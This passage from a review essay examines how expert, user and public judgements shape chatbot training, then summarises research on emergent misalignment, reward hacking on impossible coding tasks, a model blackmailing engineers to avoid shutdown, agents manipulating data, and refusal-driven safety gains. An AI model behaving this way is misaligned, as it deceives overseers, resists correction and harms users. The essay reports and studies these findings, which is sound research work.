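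Some experts also scored proposals again about three months later. Of these scores, 37.5% were unchanged and the rest had changed by one point. The paper does not report how many scores this covers, and the percentages would fit a sample of only eight. If the finding holds in a larger sample, even a perfect copy of an expert's earlier scores would often differ from her later ones.

### Votes, discussion and clearer rules

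A majority vote is the simplest way to combine judgements, and it suits disagreements that come from random error. VERA-MH and *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots' conversations with adolescents, both used the verdict shared by at least two of three raters. A vote can work well when experts broadly share a standard. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), individual clinicians judging the safety of a chatbot's answers agreed with the majority of their colleagues 80% of the time.

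Majority voting works badly when a profession is divided. If half of all psychiatrists want the hotline number first and half want a question first, the vote of a three-person panel depends on which group happens to have more members on it. Over many panels the labels cancel out, and the reward model learns to score the two answers equally, although no psychiatrist considers them equally good. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) demonstrates the same problem with two simulated people, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes it hot. A reward model that assumes all the preferences come from one person can't represent both.

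Averaging can even create a standard that nobody holds. A considered an answer good and scored it 4, while C thought it lacked something essential and scored it 2. The average was 3, which would mean the answer was a partial success.

Adjudication is better suited to errors and vague guidelines. An adjudicator can point out the question that the tired psychiatrist overlooked, or notice that the rubric never defines "crisis resources" so that the developer can fix the rubric for later cases. For ordinary splits, she may improve little on a majority vote. VERA-MH's three raters always included a psychologist, who was outvoted in only 7 of 113 two-to-one splits, so letting the psychologist decide would have changed few verdicts.

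Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication could have resolved the disagreement among their psychiatrists. They argue that one psychiatrist would have had to give up a defensible approach, and that a long discussion might only have produced conformity. They didn't try adjudication, though, and part of the dispute looks easy to settle with a rule. If the rubric had required answers to identify themselves as coming from an AI, all three psychiatrists could have applied it in the same way. Their scores would then agree because the developer had made the decision for them, but A might still think the rule unnecessary.

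Breaking a judgement into smaller parts helps experts agree on some questions. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) describes a tool that splits a legal answer into points for lawyers to assess. The lawyers' agreement on correctness rose from 0.77 to 0.88, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers. Agreement on relevance remained low. Lawyers can check a single point against the law, but its relevance depends on what the client needs to know.

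### Keeping the disagreement in the data

When experts have good reasons to differ, a developer can train the reward model on all their judgements instead of picking one. But a standard reward model can't make full use of those judgements, because it gives each answer a single score. Two answers might score equally because everyone finds them equally acceptable, or because each has enthusiastic supporters and firm opponents.

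Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators were split as when they agreed. Training on every annotator's choice did not solve the problem. The researchers therefore had the reward model predict an average score μ and a spread σ for each answer. To find contested pairs, they calculated

|μ(A) − μ(B)| − λ(σ(A) + σ(B))

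where λ is a constant chosen on separate data. A low value means that the averages are close, the spreads are wide, or both.

Given one contested pair of responses and one on which annotators agreed, this method correctly picked the contested pair 62% of the time on the MultiPref dataset. A standard Bradley-Terry model did so 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Both predicted individual annotators' preferences with about 66% accuracy, so the method's extra information about disagreement did not make its predictions less accurate. But a developer who relied on it to find disputes would still miss many of them. The datasets also consist mainly of everyday requests, where annotators often differed over length and format, so clinical disagreements may be harder or easier to detect.

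Jafari and colleagues suggest treating strong disagreement as a warning. A chatbot could respond more cautiously to the kinds of messages that divide experts, or a developer could send those messages to people for review. This is useful even if nobody knows why the experts disagreed.

Another option is to model each expert or school of thought separately. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) proposes a single model with a shared core and a separate output for each annotator. The core learns from everyone's labels, so the model needs fewer labels from each person than several independent models would. This approach suits lasting differences of professional judgement, but it handles errors poorly because the model may learn a careless rater's mistakes as if they were a point of view.

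Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to describe their approach before they start rating, so that they can be grouped by it. Lin and colleagues found that stated criteria may be a poor guide to actual scores, so a developer should also check that experts who describe the same approach rate alike. The developer then has to decide whose approach to use. A crisis service can choose psychiatrists who share its methods, but the choice is harder for the developer of a general chatbot, who often doesn't know whether the next user will be curious or in danger.

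### Asking the user

Disagreement caused by missing context needs a different remedy, because the user has the missing information. If the chatbot asks the man how old he is and whether he is alone, the psychiatrists no longer have to imagine him. As Psychiatrist B said in an interview, "I might imagine a different person than you do." More raters or a longer discussion could lead the psychiatrists to agree on an imaginary patient who might be nothing like the real man.

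A chatbot should not always ask questions first. It should tell the man with the tight chest that he needs an ambulance before it asks him anything. Physicians also disagree about when a chatbot should ask. In HealthBench, they disagreed on 30% of cases for the criteria about seeking context, the highest rate among the seven groups of criteria.

Training may discourage models from asking clarifying questions even when they should. Zhang and colleagues had a judge model grade two ways of responding to unclear requests. Answers that covered several possible meanings scored an average of 8.5 out of 10, while responses that asked what the user meant averaged 6.9. A developer who used such a judge for reward would teach the model to guess what users mean instead of asking. To prevent this, the rubric would need to give credit for necessary questions.

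### Choosing a rule

Even with complete context and clear guidelines, psychiatrists may disagree about the hotline number. Suppose three of them score one reply 5, 5 and 1, and another reply 4, 3 and 3. The first has the higher average (3.7 compared with 3.3), so a model trained on averages would learn to prefer it, although one psychiatrist thinks it is dangerous. A developer who kept the separate scores could instead compare each reply's lowest score (1 and 3) and choose the second reply.

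That rule protects users from answers that any expert considers dangerous, but it also gives the strictest expert a veto. Applied to the scores for stating an AI's limits, it would have let C decide nearly every case. Because C gave 92% of the answers the same score, the model would have learned almost nothing about which answers were better. Jafari and colleagues therefore call the way a developer combines ratings a policy choice, and ask developers to disclose which experts' perspectives shaped a system.

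## Can experts speak for the people an AI system serves?

Experts know many facts that users don't, but that doesn't mean they know what users should want. A developer who picks one psychiatrist's approach over another's is still choosing only among psychiatrists' views, even though the person in distress lives with the result.

Suppose a woman with advanced cancer asks a chatbot whether to have chemotherapy. An oncologist can estimate that patients like her live for 8 months on average without it and 11 months with it, and that the treatment will make her ill for 6 of those 11 months. If a month of illness is worth a fraction w of an ordinary month to her, chemotherapy gives her the equivalent of 6w + 5 ordinary months, which is more than 8 only if w is above 0.5. Only the patient can say what w is. She may also care about something the formula leaves out, such as living to see a grandchild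 born in ten months' time.

Facts and values are sometimes harder to separate than this. The woman has to guess how the treatment will feel, and an oncologist who has watched hundreds of people go through it may guess better than she can. People who have had the treatment know firsthand how it feels, which neither she nor the oncologist does.

Preference comparisons don't separate an expert's predictions from her values. If the oncologist prefers an answer that recommends chemotherapy, her choice reflects both her forecast and her own idea of what is tolerable, and the data doesn't record how much each contributed. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya et al., 2024) calls this *normative-empirical conflation*, the merging of judgements about what should happen with predictions about what will. Its example is a member of the public who wants a patient in a health crisis to survive but picks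 the wrong answer because she lacks medical knowledge. The oncologist may make the opposite mistake by forecasting the outcome well but judging it by priorities the patient doesn't share.

A chatbot can avoid part of the problem by giving the woman the odds and asking what matters most to her. But a developer still has to decide what the chatbot does by default, such as whether it mentions survival odds before she asks.

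### The case for experts

Professionals have some claim to a say on values too. They work under codes of ethics, owe duties to vulnerable people, and have seen what happens to those who follow bad advice. They may also resist flattery that users would reward.

Experts' experience of consequences matters most where a mistake is hard for the user to foresee. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) examined chatbot advice for people whose partners use phones, trackers or shared accounts to watch and control them. Expert raters checked 268 answers from four chatbots against trusted sources and found 86% inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe. The most common safety faults, which a frightened person might miss in clear advice, were failing to warn that the abuser might notice the survivor collecting evidence, and failing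 to warn that a change, such as removing spyware, could make the abuse worse.

A professional body's approval is weaker evidence than a check of this kind. The National Domestic Violence Hotline in the United States recommends Ruth, one of the four chatbots. Raters checked only 43 of Ruth's answers, but they found inaccuracies in 62% of those, the highest share among the four chatbots.

Professional duties may not carry over to data work. A therapist who ignores a patient's suicidal thoughts can lose her licence. When she compares two chatbot answers for a data company, she has no patient to look after and will probably never learn what happened to anyone who received such an answer. Codes of ethics also leave many questions unsettled, which is why the three psychiatrists could hold different but defensible standards.

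In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) found that users and licensed therapists both rated AI models' answers as clearer, more respectful and more supportive than therapists' answers. The 150 users and 23 therapists rated answers to questions from an online counselling forum. Each participant saw three questions, each with one answer from a therapist and one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama, and the researchers did not mention AI until the ratings were complete. If professionals resist flattery better than users do, the therapists should have been harder to please.

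The therapists thus showed no special resistance to an agreeable tone. But the study didn't test flattery directly, because the questionnaire didn't ask whether an answer told people what they wanted to hear, and the researchers had checked that none of the answers was harmful. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of studies comparing models with physicians, found a similar pattern. Models' answers scored about one standard deviation higher for empathy overall, and they tended to equal or beat physicians' answers whether patients, clinicians or other people judged them.

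Experts may also be swayed by length as much as users are, or more. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, three physiotherapists gave a model's answer of about 290 words a median of 5 for comprehensiveness, and a human's answer of about 55 words a median of 2. This is only one pair of answers, and a longer answer usually does contain more, but NVIDIA's specialists also preferred longer answers more strongly than its generalists did. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, by contrast, patients with questions about weight-loss surgery rated models' answers slightly too long and physicians' answers slightly too short.

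There is some evidence on the other side. In a study by Kumar and colleagues, crowdworkers rated supportive conversations more generously than communication experts did. In *COACH meets QUORUM* (2026), a study of computer-generated health counselling, six experts wrote 79 remarks about the advice, about a quarter of them complaints that its tone was condescending, too direct or unsympathetic. The experts' scores varied less than users' scores, so a developer who relied only on experts might underestimate how differently people react to the same kind of advice.

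Professions also have interests to protect, and therapists have an obvious stake in whether chatbots succeed. The therapists in the counselling study were reluctant to recommend AI for anything beyond general information. They may have had reasons other than self-interest, since 74% of participants said they would rather go to a human therapist themselves. The therapists also rated the models' answers above human therapists' answers, perhaps because they were poor at telling them apart. Hiding the source of an answer is a simple precaution against this kind of bias, but it can't remove an interest that affects what experts think a good answer should recommend. For example, therapists who write a rubric might require every answer to suggest therapy.

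### Moral philosophers as graders

Moral philosophers have a different claim to authority because they study values. *MoReBench* (2025) tests moral reasoning on 1,000 dilemmas, using 23,018 criteria written by 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. In 59% of the dilemmas, the AI model advises a person, such as someone wondering whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend made to show she cared. In the others, the model must act on its own, for instance as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

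One expert wrote each rubric and another reviewed it. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and a judge model checks whether the tested model's reasoning meets it. The table shows the average share of criteria that 14 models satisfied.

| What the criteria assess | Satisfied |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% |
| Reasoning clearly and systematically | 53.6% |
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
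| Helping the person see the options and their effects | 50.1% |
| Weighing the considerations against one another | 47.9% |

The low scores may exaggerate the models' weaknesses. The judge read the text that a model produces while working towards an answer, but for commercial models this is often only a summary, which could omit points in the full text. Even human experts, asked to write good arguments of around 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas, averaged only 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

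A second group of experts then argued for the opposite conclusions and averaged 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests philosophers can set standards for reasoning without dictating the decision. In the cancer example, they could require an answer to discuss survival, side effects and the woman's wishes, but leave the choice to her.

The choice of considerations still involves values. Two experts who checked the same answers agreed well on which criteria the answers met (kappa was 0.75), so the criteria were clear enough to apply, but other people might have written different ones. About 83% of the experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, none came from Africa or South America, and 74% were men. In a companion test, models have to reason within the moral theories of Aristotle, Kant, Bentham, Scanlon and Gauthier, all of which belong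 to Western philosophy.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the philosophers often wrote their own way of arguing into the criteria. The instructions in *MoReBench* were to describe what most good answers would include, without tying a criterion to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked the 11,450 public criteria and proposed new wording for those it flagged as breaking this rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The two models rewrote 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

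Some of that increase was inevitable, because more general criteria are easier to meet. The two language models that decided which of the philosophers' requirements were too specific were also among the models tested. On the rewritten criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2. The revised test may be fairer, but it seems to have lost much of its ability to distinguish strong models from weak ones.

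Zhu and Lazar also had 11 models write rubrics for the same dilemmas. For 100 of the dilemmas, they counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. The models' extra points were mostly about framing the problem and being practical. The philosophers more often added general duties and effects on careers, relationships and institutions. Having more points doesn't make a rubric better. Both studies also left out people who had faced such dilemmas themselves and could best judge what was missing.

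### Lived experience

In *Towards Experience-Centered AI*, Gautam, Chandra and colleagues argue that people who have lived through a situation have expertise of their own, and that developers should draw on it throughout design and testing. Their paper offers a conceptual framework and no experiment, but the study of technology-facilitated abuse put a similar idea into practice. None of that study's researchers had experienced abuse by a partner, so they left it to 114 survivors to judge how confident people would feel about acting on the advice and how difficult they would find it.

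Some survivors found the answers "overwhelmingly long" or hard to follow, and mentioned costs and practical obstacles that a technically correct answer can easily leave out. For example, all four chatbots suggested radio-frequency detectors for finding hidden devices. The experts objected that the detectors are largely ineffective, while survivors pointed out that they are expensive and complicated. Survivors also worried, as the experts had, that some advice could provoke the abuser.

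The experts and the survivors judged different things, and an answer can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, changing a password is easy, but it won't stop a former partner from posting intimate videos. A chatbot trained only on survivors' ratings might learn to give simple advice that doesn't work, and one trained only on experts' ratings might give sound advice that people can't afford or carry out.

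In *ClinAlign*, physicians and the chatbots' original users often chose different answers. Their choices alone can't show who was right. Asking both groups for their reasons would help separate users' mistakes, such as overlooking a dangerous dose, from preferences that may not need correcting, such as wanting a shorter answer.

### Asking the public

Some choices affect people outside the conversation, and the individual user has no special authority over those choices. Developers have tried consulting the public instead.

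An early attempt to involve the public built on *Constitutional AI*, a method in which a language model judges answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic had put together its own constitution, and *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) sought one from the public. According to *C3AI* (2025), people contributed guidelines through a voting system, and the researchers selected guidelines based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand, and trained a model on the result.

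According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), this model performed at least as well as the one trained on Anthropic's constitution. A written constitution also lets people read and debate a model's principles, which they can hardly do with thousands of raters' choices. But *Alignment as Jurisprudence* also notes that the process involves a kind of majority rule, in which principles that most participants chose would govern everyone else.

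OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international consultation. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal answer may be a matter of opinion, ranking four answers to each prompt and explaining their choices. OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. The participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

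The 80% figure may overstate how well the document reflects people's views. GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from data on human preferences, so it may have ranked answers as people would even where the document was vague. Also, all the participants read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

Participants judged individual answers without weighing their wider effects. A voter might reasonably want a chatbot to write a persuasive political message, but she can't see from one conversation what would happen if campaigns generated millions of them. OpenAI considered such risks in an internal review, then adopted some of the proposed changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not check with the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents this kind of consultation as a way to help keep humanity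 in control of how AI behaves, although for now the company makes the final decisions.

### Dividing the work

Konya and colleagues propose that the public should set the goals and experts should work out how to achieve them. They tried this for three kinds of mental health question, ranging from general information to high-risk situations:

- About 300 members of the American public discussed what a chatbot should achieve or avoid, and GPT-4 turned widely shared views into draft objectives.
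- Seven mental health experts revised the drafts, and about 300 members of the public voted on them. The researchers kept an objective only if it had more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in the least supportive group.
- The experts wrote rules that they expected to achieve the objectives, such as what a chatbot should do when a user seems to be in danger. Several experts judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective.

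Between 96% and 98% of the public supported the final sets of objectives, compared with 76% for a mental health policy from an earlier project. A judge model then used the rules to score 65 answers, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with the experts' judgments of how well the answers served the objectives. The researchers did not train a model with the rules, so it's unclear whether the rules would still work in reinforcement learning.

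Support was high because people find it easier to agree on goals than on policies, as Konya and colleagues partly acknowledge. Nearly everyone wants cancer patients to live longer and suffer less, but a vote for both goals doesn't settle the hard question of how much suffering to accept for how much more time.

The public's vote ranked the objectives, but the formula that turns the rules into a score doesn't use the ranking and gives every objective equal weight. Suppose a rule tells a chatbot to give a suicidal person a hotline number in its first reply. For the objective of getting help quickly, five of seven experts think the rule helps and one thinks it hurts, which gives (5 − 1) / 7 = 0.57. For keeping the person talking, one thinks it helps and four think it hurts, which gives −0.43. The average is 0.07, so the rule has almost no influence on the score. If getting help quickly counted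 twice as much, the average would be 0.24.

Prakash and colleagues divide the work differently, with experts checking whether advice is accurate, complete and safe, and survivors judging whether they could act on it. Separating the two judgements makes it easier to see why an answer failed. A developer would still need a rule for answers that pass one test and fail the other. It could require an answer to pass the experts' safety check before survivors' ratings count, since dangerous advice can do more damage when it is easy to follow.

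Zhu and Lazar suggest that models could write the rubrics under human supervision. This would save experts' time, but a supervisor can more easily correct a bad criterion than notice a missing one. Supervisors would therefore need to include people who know from experience what an answer is likely to leave out.

None of these arrangements can supply w for the woman with cancer. A survey might find that the average person puts it at 0.6, which would favour chemotherapy, while she would put it at 0.3. Experts can make sure the chatbot gives her the right odds, former patients can describe what the treatment is like, and the public can help decide whether the chatbot should raise the subject of survival unprompted. The chatbot still has to ask her what she wants, and training has to reward it for asking.

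## Does good behaviour learned in one field carry over to others?

Suppose oncologists train a chatbot to ask patients what matters to them before it discusses chemotherapy. A man then asks it whether to accept a settlement from his former employer or go to court. It can estimate his chances of winning, but only he knows how much he would mind two more years of litigation. The chatbot will ask him about this if it has learned to ask whenever an answer depends on someone's priorities. But if it has learned to ask only when discussing chemotherapy, then experts in law, finance, teaching and many other fields will have to train it too.

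No developer can collect expert data for every situation. Even OpenAI's physicians can review only a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's answers about health, and health is only one of its subjects. The usefulness of expert data therefore depends on *generalisation*, how far a model applies what it learned in training to unfamiliar cases. Some of the clearest evidence of generalisation between fields comes from experiments that taught models to behave badly.

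### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to programming. For example, it claimed that AI should enslave humans, and it gave users harmful or illegal advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

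Betley and colleagues call this effect *emergent misalignment*. Models trained on secure code did not develop it, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the effect. The researchers suggest that it depends on whether the assistant seems to intend harm.

Training a model on wrong medical advice can also make it misbehave in unrelated areas. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 health questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They did the same for law, education, car maintenance and four other fields. Training GPT-4o on the wrong answers from any of these fields made it misaligned on a test of 44 varied prompts, while training on the correct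 answers did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, such as telling people never to see a doctor. This matters for expert data because non-specialists are likely to miss subtle errors.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. One feature, which normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters, had become more active in every misaligned model. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better.

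One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its initial training text. Fine-tuning on wrong advice makes the model more likely to give such advice, and it can do this by making the model more likely to imitate malicious characters. Those characters also lie and break the law, so the model's behaviour changes in other fields too.

### Could specialists' mistakes do the same?

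Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health answers in sets of 6,000 to find out how much bad data causes misalignment. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers (1,500) were wrong. For insecure code, it took 75%. The feature linked to dubious characters became more active with only 5% bad data, when behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when a judge model rewarded wrong answers, so a badly mistaken reward could do harm well beyond its own field.

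Specialists' ordinary mistakes are probably much less dangerous than deliberately wrong answers. In these experiments, a language model had been told to write wrong answers, whereas a physician who gets a dose wrong is still trying to help. When Wang and colleagues trained models on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had also become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned beforehand. Betley and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the datasets known to cause the effect are at least partly synthetic.

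Mixing in other data also helps keep bad advice in one field from making a model misaligned more broadly. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six small models trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, with ordinary chat making up half of the training data. Only one, trained on risky financial advice, became noticeably misaligned, and bad medical advice had a negligible effect. Commercial post-training also mixes specialists' answers with much other material, so scattered errors by specialists are more likely to make a model's medical answers worse than to make it malicious.

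Measured rates of misalignment also depend on the method. In *Position*, a critical review of this kind of research, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) graded the same answers with different judge settings and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small Llama model on harmless but odd material about unpopular tastes in art, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A rate of a few per cent may therefore reflect unusual training data of any kind. The 20% that Betley and colleagues found is harder to dismiss, especially since secure code did not produce a similar effect.

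The damage was also easy to repair. Training on fewer than 150 examples of secure code almost eliminated misalignment in a model that had learned to write insecure code. The same amount of correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving a misalignment rate of 0.5%. Good medical answers therefore improved behaviour outside medicine, but they did so by restoring a model that had recently been well behaved.

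### OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits

OpenAI researchers then tested whether training in good behaviour could improve an undamaged model in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) chose 15 traits they wanted a model to have, including truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness, and planning for what could go wrong. Another trait, which they call situational attunement, means reading a user's real state and giving help in a form the person can use right away. This is close to human sensitivity in a system.

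A language model wrote the training conversations. It received a description of one trait and one of 12 fields, such as health, law, education or engineering, and generated a realistic situation in which showing that trait would be difficult. A health conversation might involve helping someone come off a medication safely. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response and a list of faults to avoid.

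The researchers used these conversations for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning and OpenAI's standard data for the other 95%. They compared this model with a *compute-matched baseline*, a model that started from the same point and received the same amount of training, all on standard data. OpenAI's reports on its commercial models did not include this kind of ablation.

The model with trait training did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations, which the researchers describe as independently constructed. The evaluations covered deception, reward hacking, safety, health and mental health, among other subjects. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for multiple tests, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model was significantly worse on 3 evaluations.

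### Training in one field and testing in another

The model's training covered 12 fields, so some of the tests may have resembled it. The researchers therefore trained another version with only health conversations in the 5%, and tested it on other subjects. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, 14 of them significantly, and was significantly worse on one. The table gives four results as scores out of 100, where higher is better.

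| Test | Baseline | Health conversations only |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6 | 40.0 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 59.5 | 66.3 |
| Questions about alignment | 94.0 | 98.3 |
| General misalignment | 84.0 | 87.7 |

The difference on general misalignment could be due to chance. The improvement in coding is the most striking, because conversations about symptoms or treatment don't teach a model how to write software.

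In the reverse experiment, the researchers left health and science out of the 5%. The model still improved on health and mental health evaluations, including some that used physicians' rubrics. The standard data may well have contained medical material, but that can't explain the improvement, because the baseline was trained on even more of the standard data. The model probably already had enough medical knowledge, and the extra training made it more careful or honest in using it.

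Another version was trained on the same conversations but rewarded instead for being helpful and following instructions. On ten representative tests, it showed no significant improvement over the baseline, while the original version improved significantly on seven. The gains evidently depended on what the criteria rewarded, not just on the conversations.

This is good evidence of transfer between fields, but it doesn't show that human experts have to supply the training data, because the training conversations were synthetic. Physicians contributed through the tests, which included the rubrics they wrote for HealthBench. The study also doesn't show that experts are unnecessary, because OpenAI did not compare criteria written by physicians with criteria written by generalists or a language model.

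In a blog post about the study, Jagadeesh and colleagues add that OpenAI's models trained with a lot of health data do especially well on other tests of alignment and safety. They give no figures, and these models may differ from others in more than their health data.

### Other explanations for the gains

A model can sometimes improve its safety scores by refusing to answer, whether or not the refusal helps the user. On the alignment tests, the model with trait training refused 23.9% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. The largest increase was on a test of emotional reliance, where refusals rose from 7% to 40% as the model's score became perfect.

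Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared only cases in which neither model refused. The model with trait training did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 11 points out of 100. But seven of the 20 tests measured traits the model had been trained on, and the average gain on the other 13 was about 6 points. The gain was close to zero for scheming and for deception in written reasoning, so refusals may account for most of the improvement on those two.

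Models may also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used material from real conversations, which makes them harder to recognise as tests. The model improved on 14 of these, but only by 3.6 points on average, which implies an average gain of about 11 points on the other 37. The benefit for users may therefore be much smaller than the headline figure.

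Some of the tests are flawed. Gupta and colleagues examined DeceptionBench, one of the public tests on which OpenAI reports an improvement, and found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to decide whether an answer was deceptive. They also object that it asks models to play roles, which makes it hard to tell deception from following instructions. Even the result for impossible coding tasks depends on how it is measured. In a separate OpenAI test of how easily a monitor could detect misconduct, the baseline and the model trained in all 12 fields both cheated on such tasks about half the time.

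The model with trait training also gained 7.1 points on a test of software engineering and 4.7 on one of advanced science. This reassured the researchers that good behaviour had not reduced the model's abilities. The gains could also mean that this training run simply went better than the baseline's, which might explain some of the improvement in behaviour too. The published margins of error reflect differences between test answers, so they do not show how much the results would change if OpenAI repeated the training.

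It is also unclear how far "good behaviour" is a single trait that training could improve all at once. Across 13 OpenAI models and 33 alignment tests, the average correlation between scores on any two tests was 0.107. That is more than chance would produce, but a model's score on one test is still a weak predictor of its score on another.

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment yet. Several of the researchers also helped build the HealthBench tests, and many of the other evaluations are internal to OpenAI. A replication with another company's model and outside tests would be more convincing than further tests of the same models.

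### Hostile prompts and harmful training

Good behaviour is of limited use if a user can remove it with one instruction. Jagadeesh and colleagues added prompts that told the models to play a character, such as a medical adviser who makes overconfident claims and leaves out important facts. The table shows the average score on five health and mental health tests, where higher is better.

| Character in the prompt | Baseline | With trait training |
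|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Bad medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Source of harmful mental health answers | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

Trait training had made harmful instructions less effective, but it had not made the model ignore instructions in general. Both models improved by about the same amount when the prompt asked for a careful adviser. However, the test used only two harmful characters, and a determined attacker would keep trying different prompts until one worked.

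Further training is a more powerful way to change a model. The researchers fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice, one with trait training and one that had received no reinforcement learning. Their HealthBench scores fell by similar amounts, 0.31 and 0.35 respectively. On three tests of behaviour outside medicine, the average fall was about 0.10 for the model with trait training and 0.36 for the other. Trait training may therefore have limited emergent misalignment, but ordinary reinforcement learning might have done the same. The researchers say the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because they did not use their usual baseline.

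Developers also need to know whether good behaviour survives long training on other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports progress in using AI systems to correct faults in models, but acknowledges that its researchers did not test whether the improvements survive such training. If later training in coding or sales can erase habits that physicians helped to teach, developers will have to keep including the physicians' data.

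### Where good behaviour fails to carry over

A model can also learn to pass a test without learning much else. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe fictional dilemmas in which AI models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training on prompts very similar to these dilemmas greatly reduced the blackmail. According to Anthropic's shorter account of the work, *Teaching Claude why*, this training did not improve the model's results on a separate assessment of alignment.

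Other material worked better, even though it looked nothing like the tests. It included documents about the principles Anthropic wants its Claude models to follow, and stories about AI systems behaving admirably. Anthropic also found that demonstrations of good behaviour were often insufficient, and that teaching the model to explain the reasons for it was more effective. If the same is true of expert data, physicians should record why they prefer an answer as well as which one. A reason such as "put the most urgent step first, because a frightened reader may stop there" could also improve an answer to someone who smells gas, whereas "call an ambulance" applies to only a few emergencies.

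Different models can also learn different lessons from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on different documents about how a model should behave, then gave both identical training in good behaviour. The two models adopted different values in new situations. A developer who buys a dataset that worked well for another company's model therefore can't assume that it will have the same effect on their own.

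Transfer can be especially difficult for *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares models that imitated a safe teacher with models that imitated one that ignored safety. Both learned the training tasks about equally easily, but safe behaviour was considerably harder to carry over to new tasks. The paper attributes this partly to the complicated way safe behaviour depends on the task. For example, acting at once is the safe choice for someone with chest pain, but someone who has just received a settlement offer may be safer waiting for a lawyer to read it before signing.

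*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports that good behaviour carried over only partly. Agents trained to respect limits on their authority in one kind of task committed no violations in 48 attempts at that task. In a different kind of task, allocating resources, they still broke the rules for gain in 27.4% of attempts, about 40% lower than the 45.2% for agents without the safety training.

Even a small change of setting can affect how an AI agent behaves. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), agents checked whether experimental data met a statistical threshold and then wrote a report. They misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, often by manipulating the data, but in only 4.5% when it was for renewing a research grant, although the work was nearly identical. A developer who had tested only the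 grant renewal would have thought the agents were honest. Specialists can therefore be useful as testers even if their field supplied no training data, because they can recognise differences between situations in their work that an outsider would overlook.

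## How do pay, working conditions and security affect expert data?

Noticing such differences takes time and attention, but many specialists do this work under a time limit and without knowing who the client is. A physician who would catch a dangerous answer in her own clinic may miss it if she loses her pay for taking longer than ten minutes, and the finished dataset may not show that she missed it.

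### From the laboratory to the contractor

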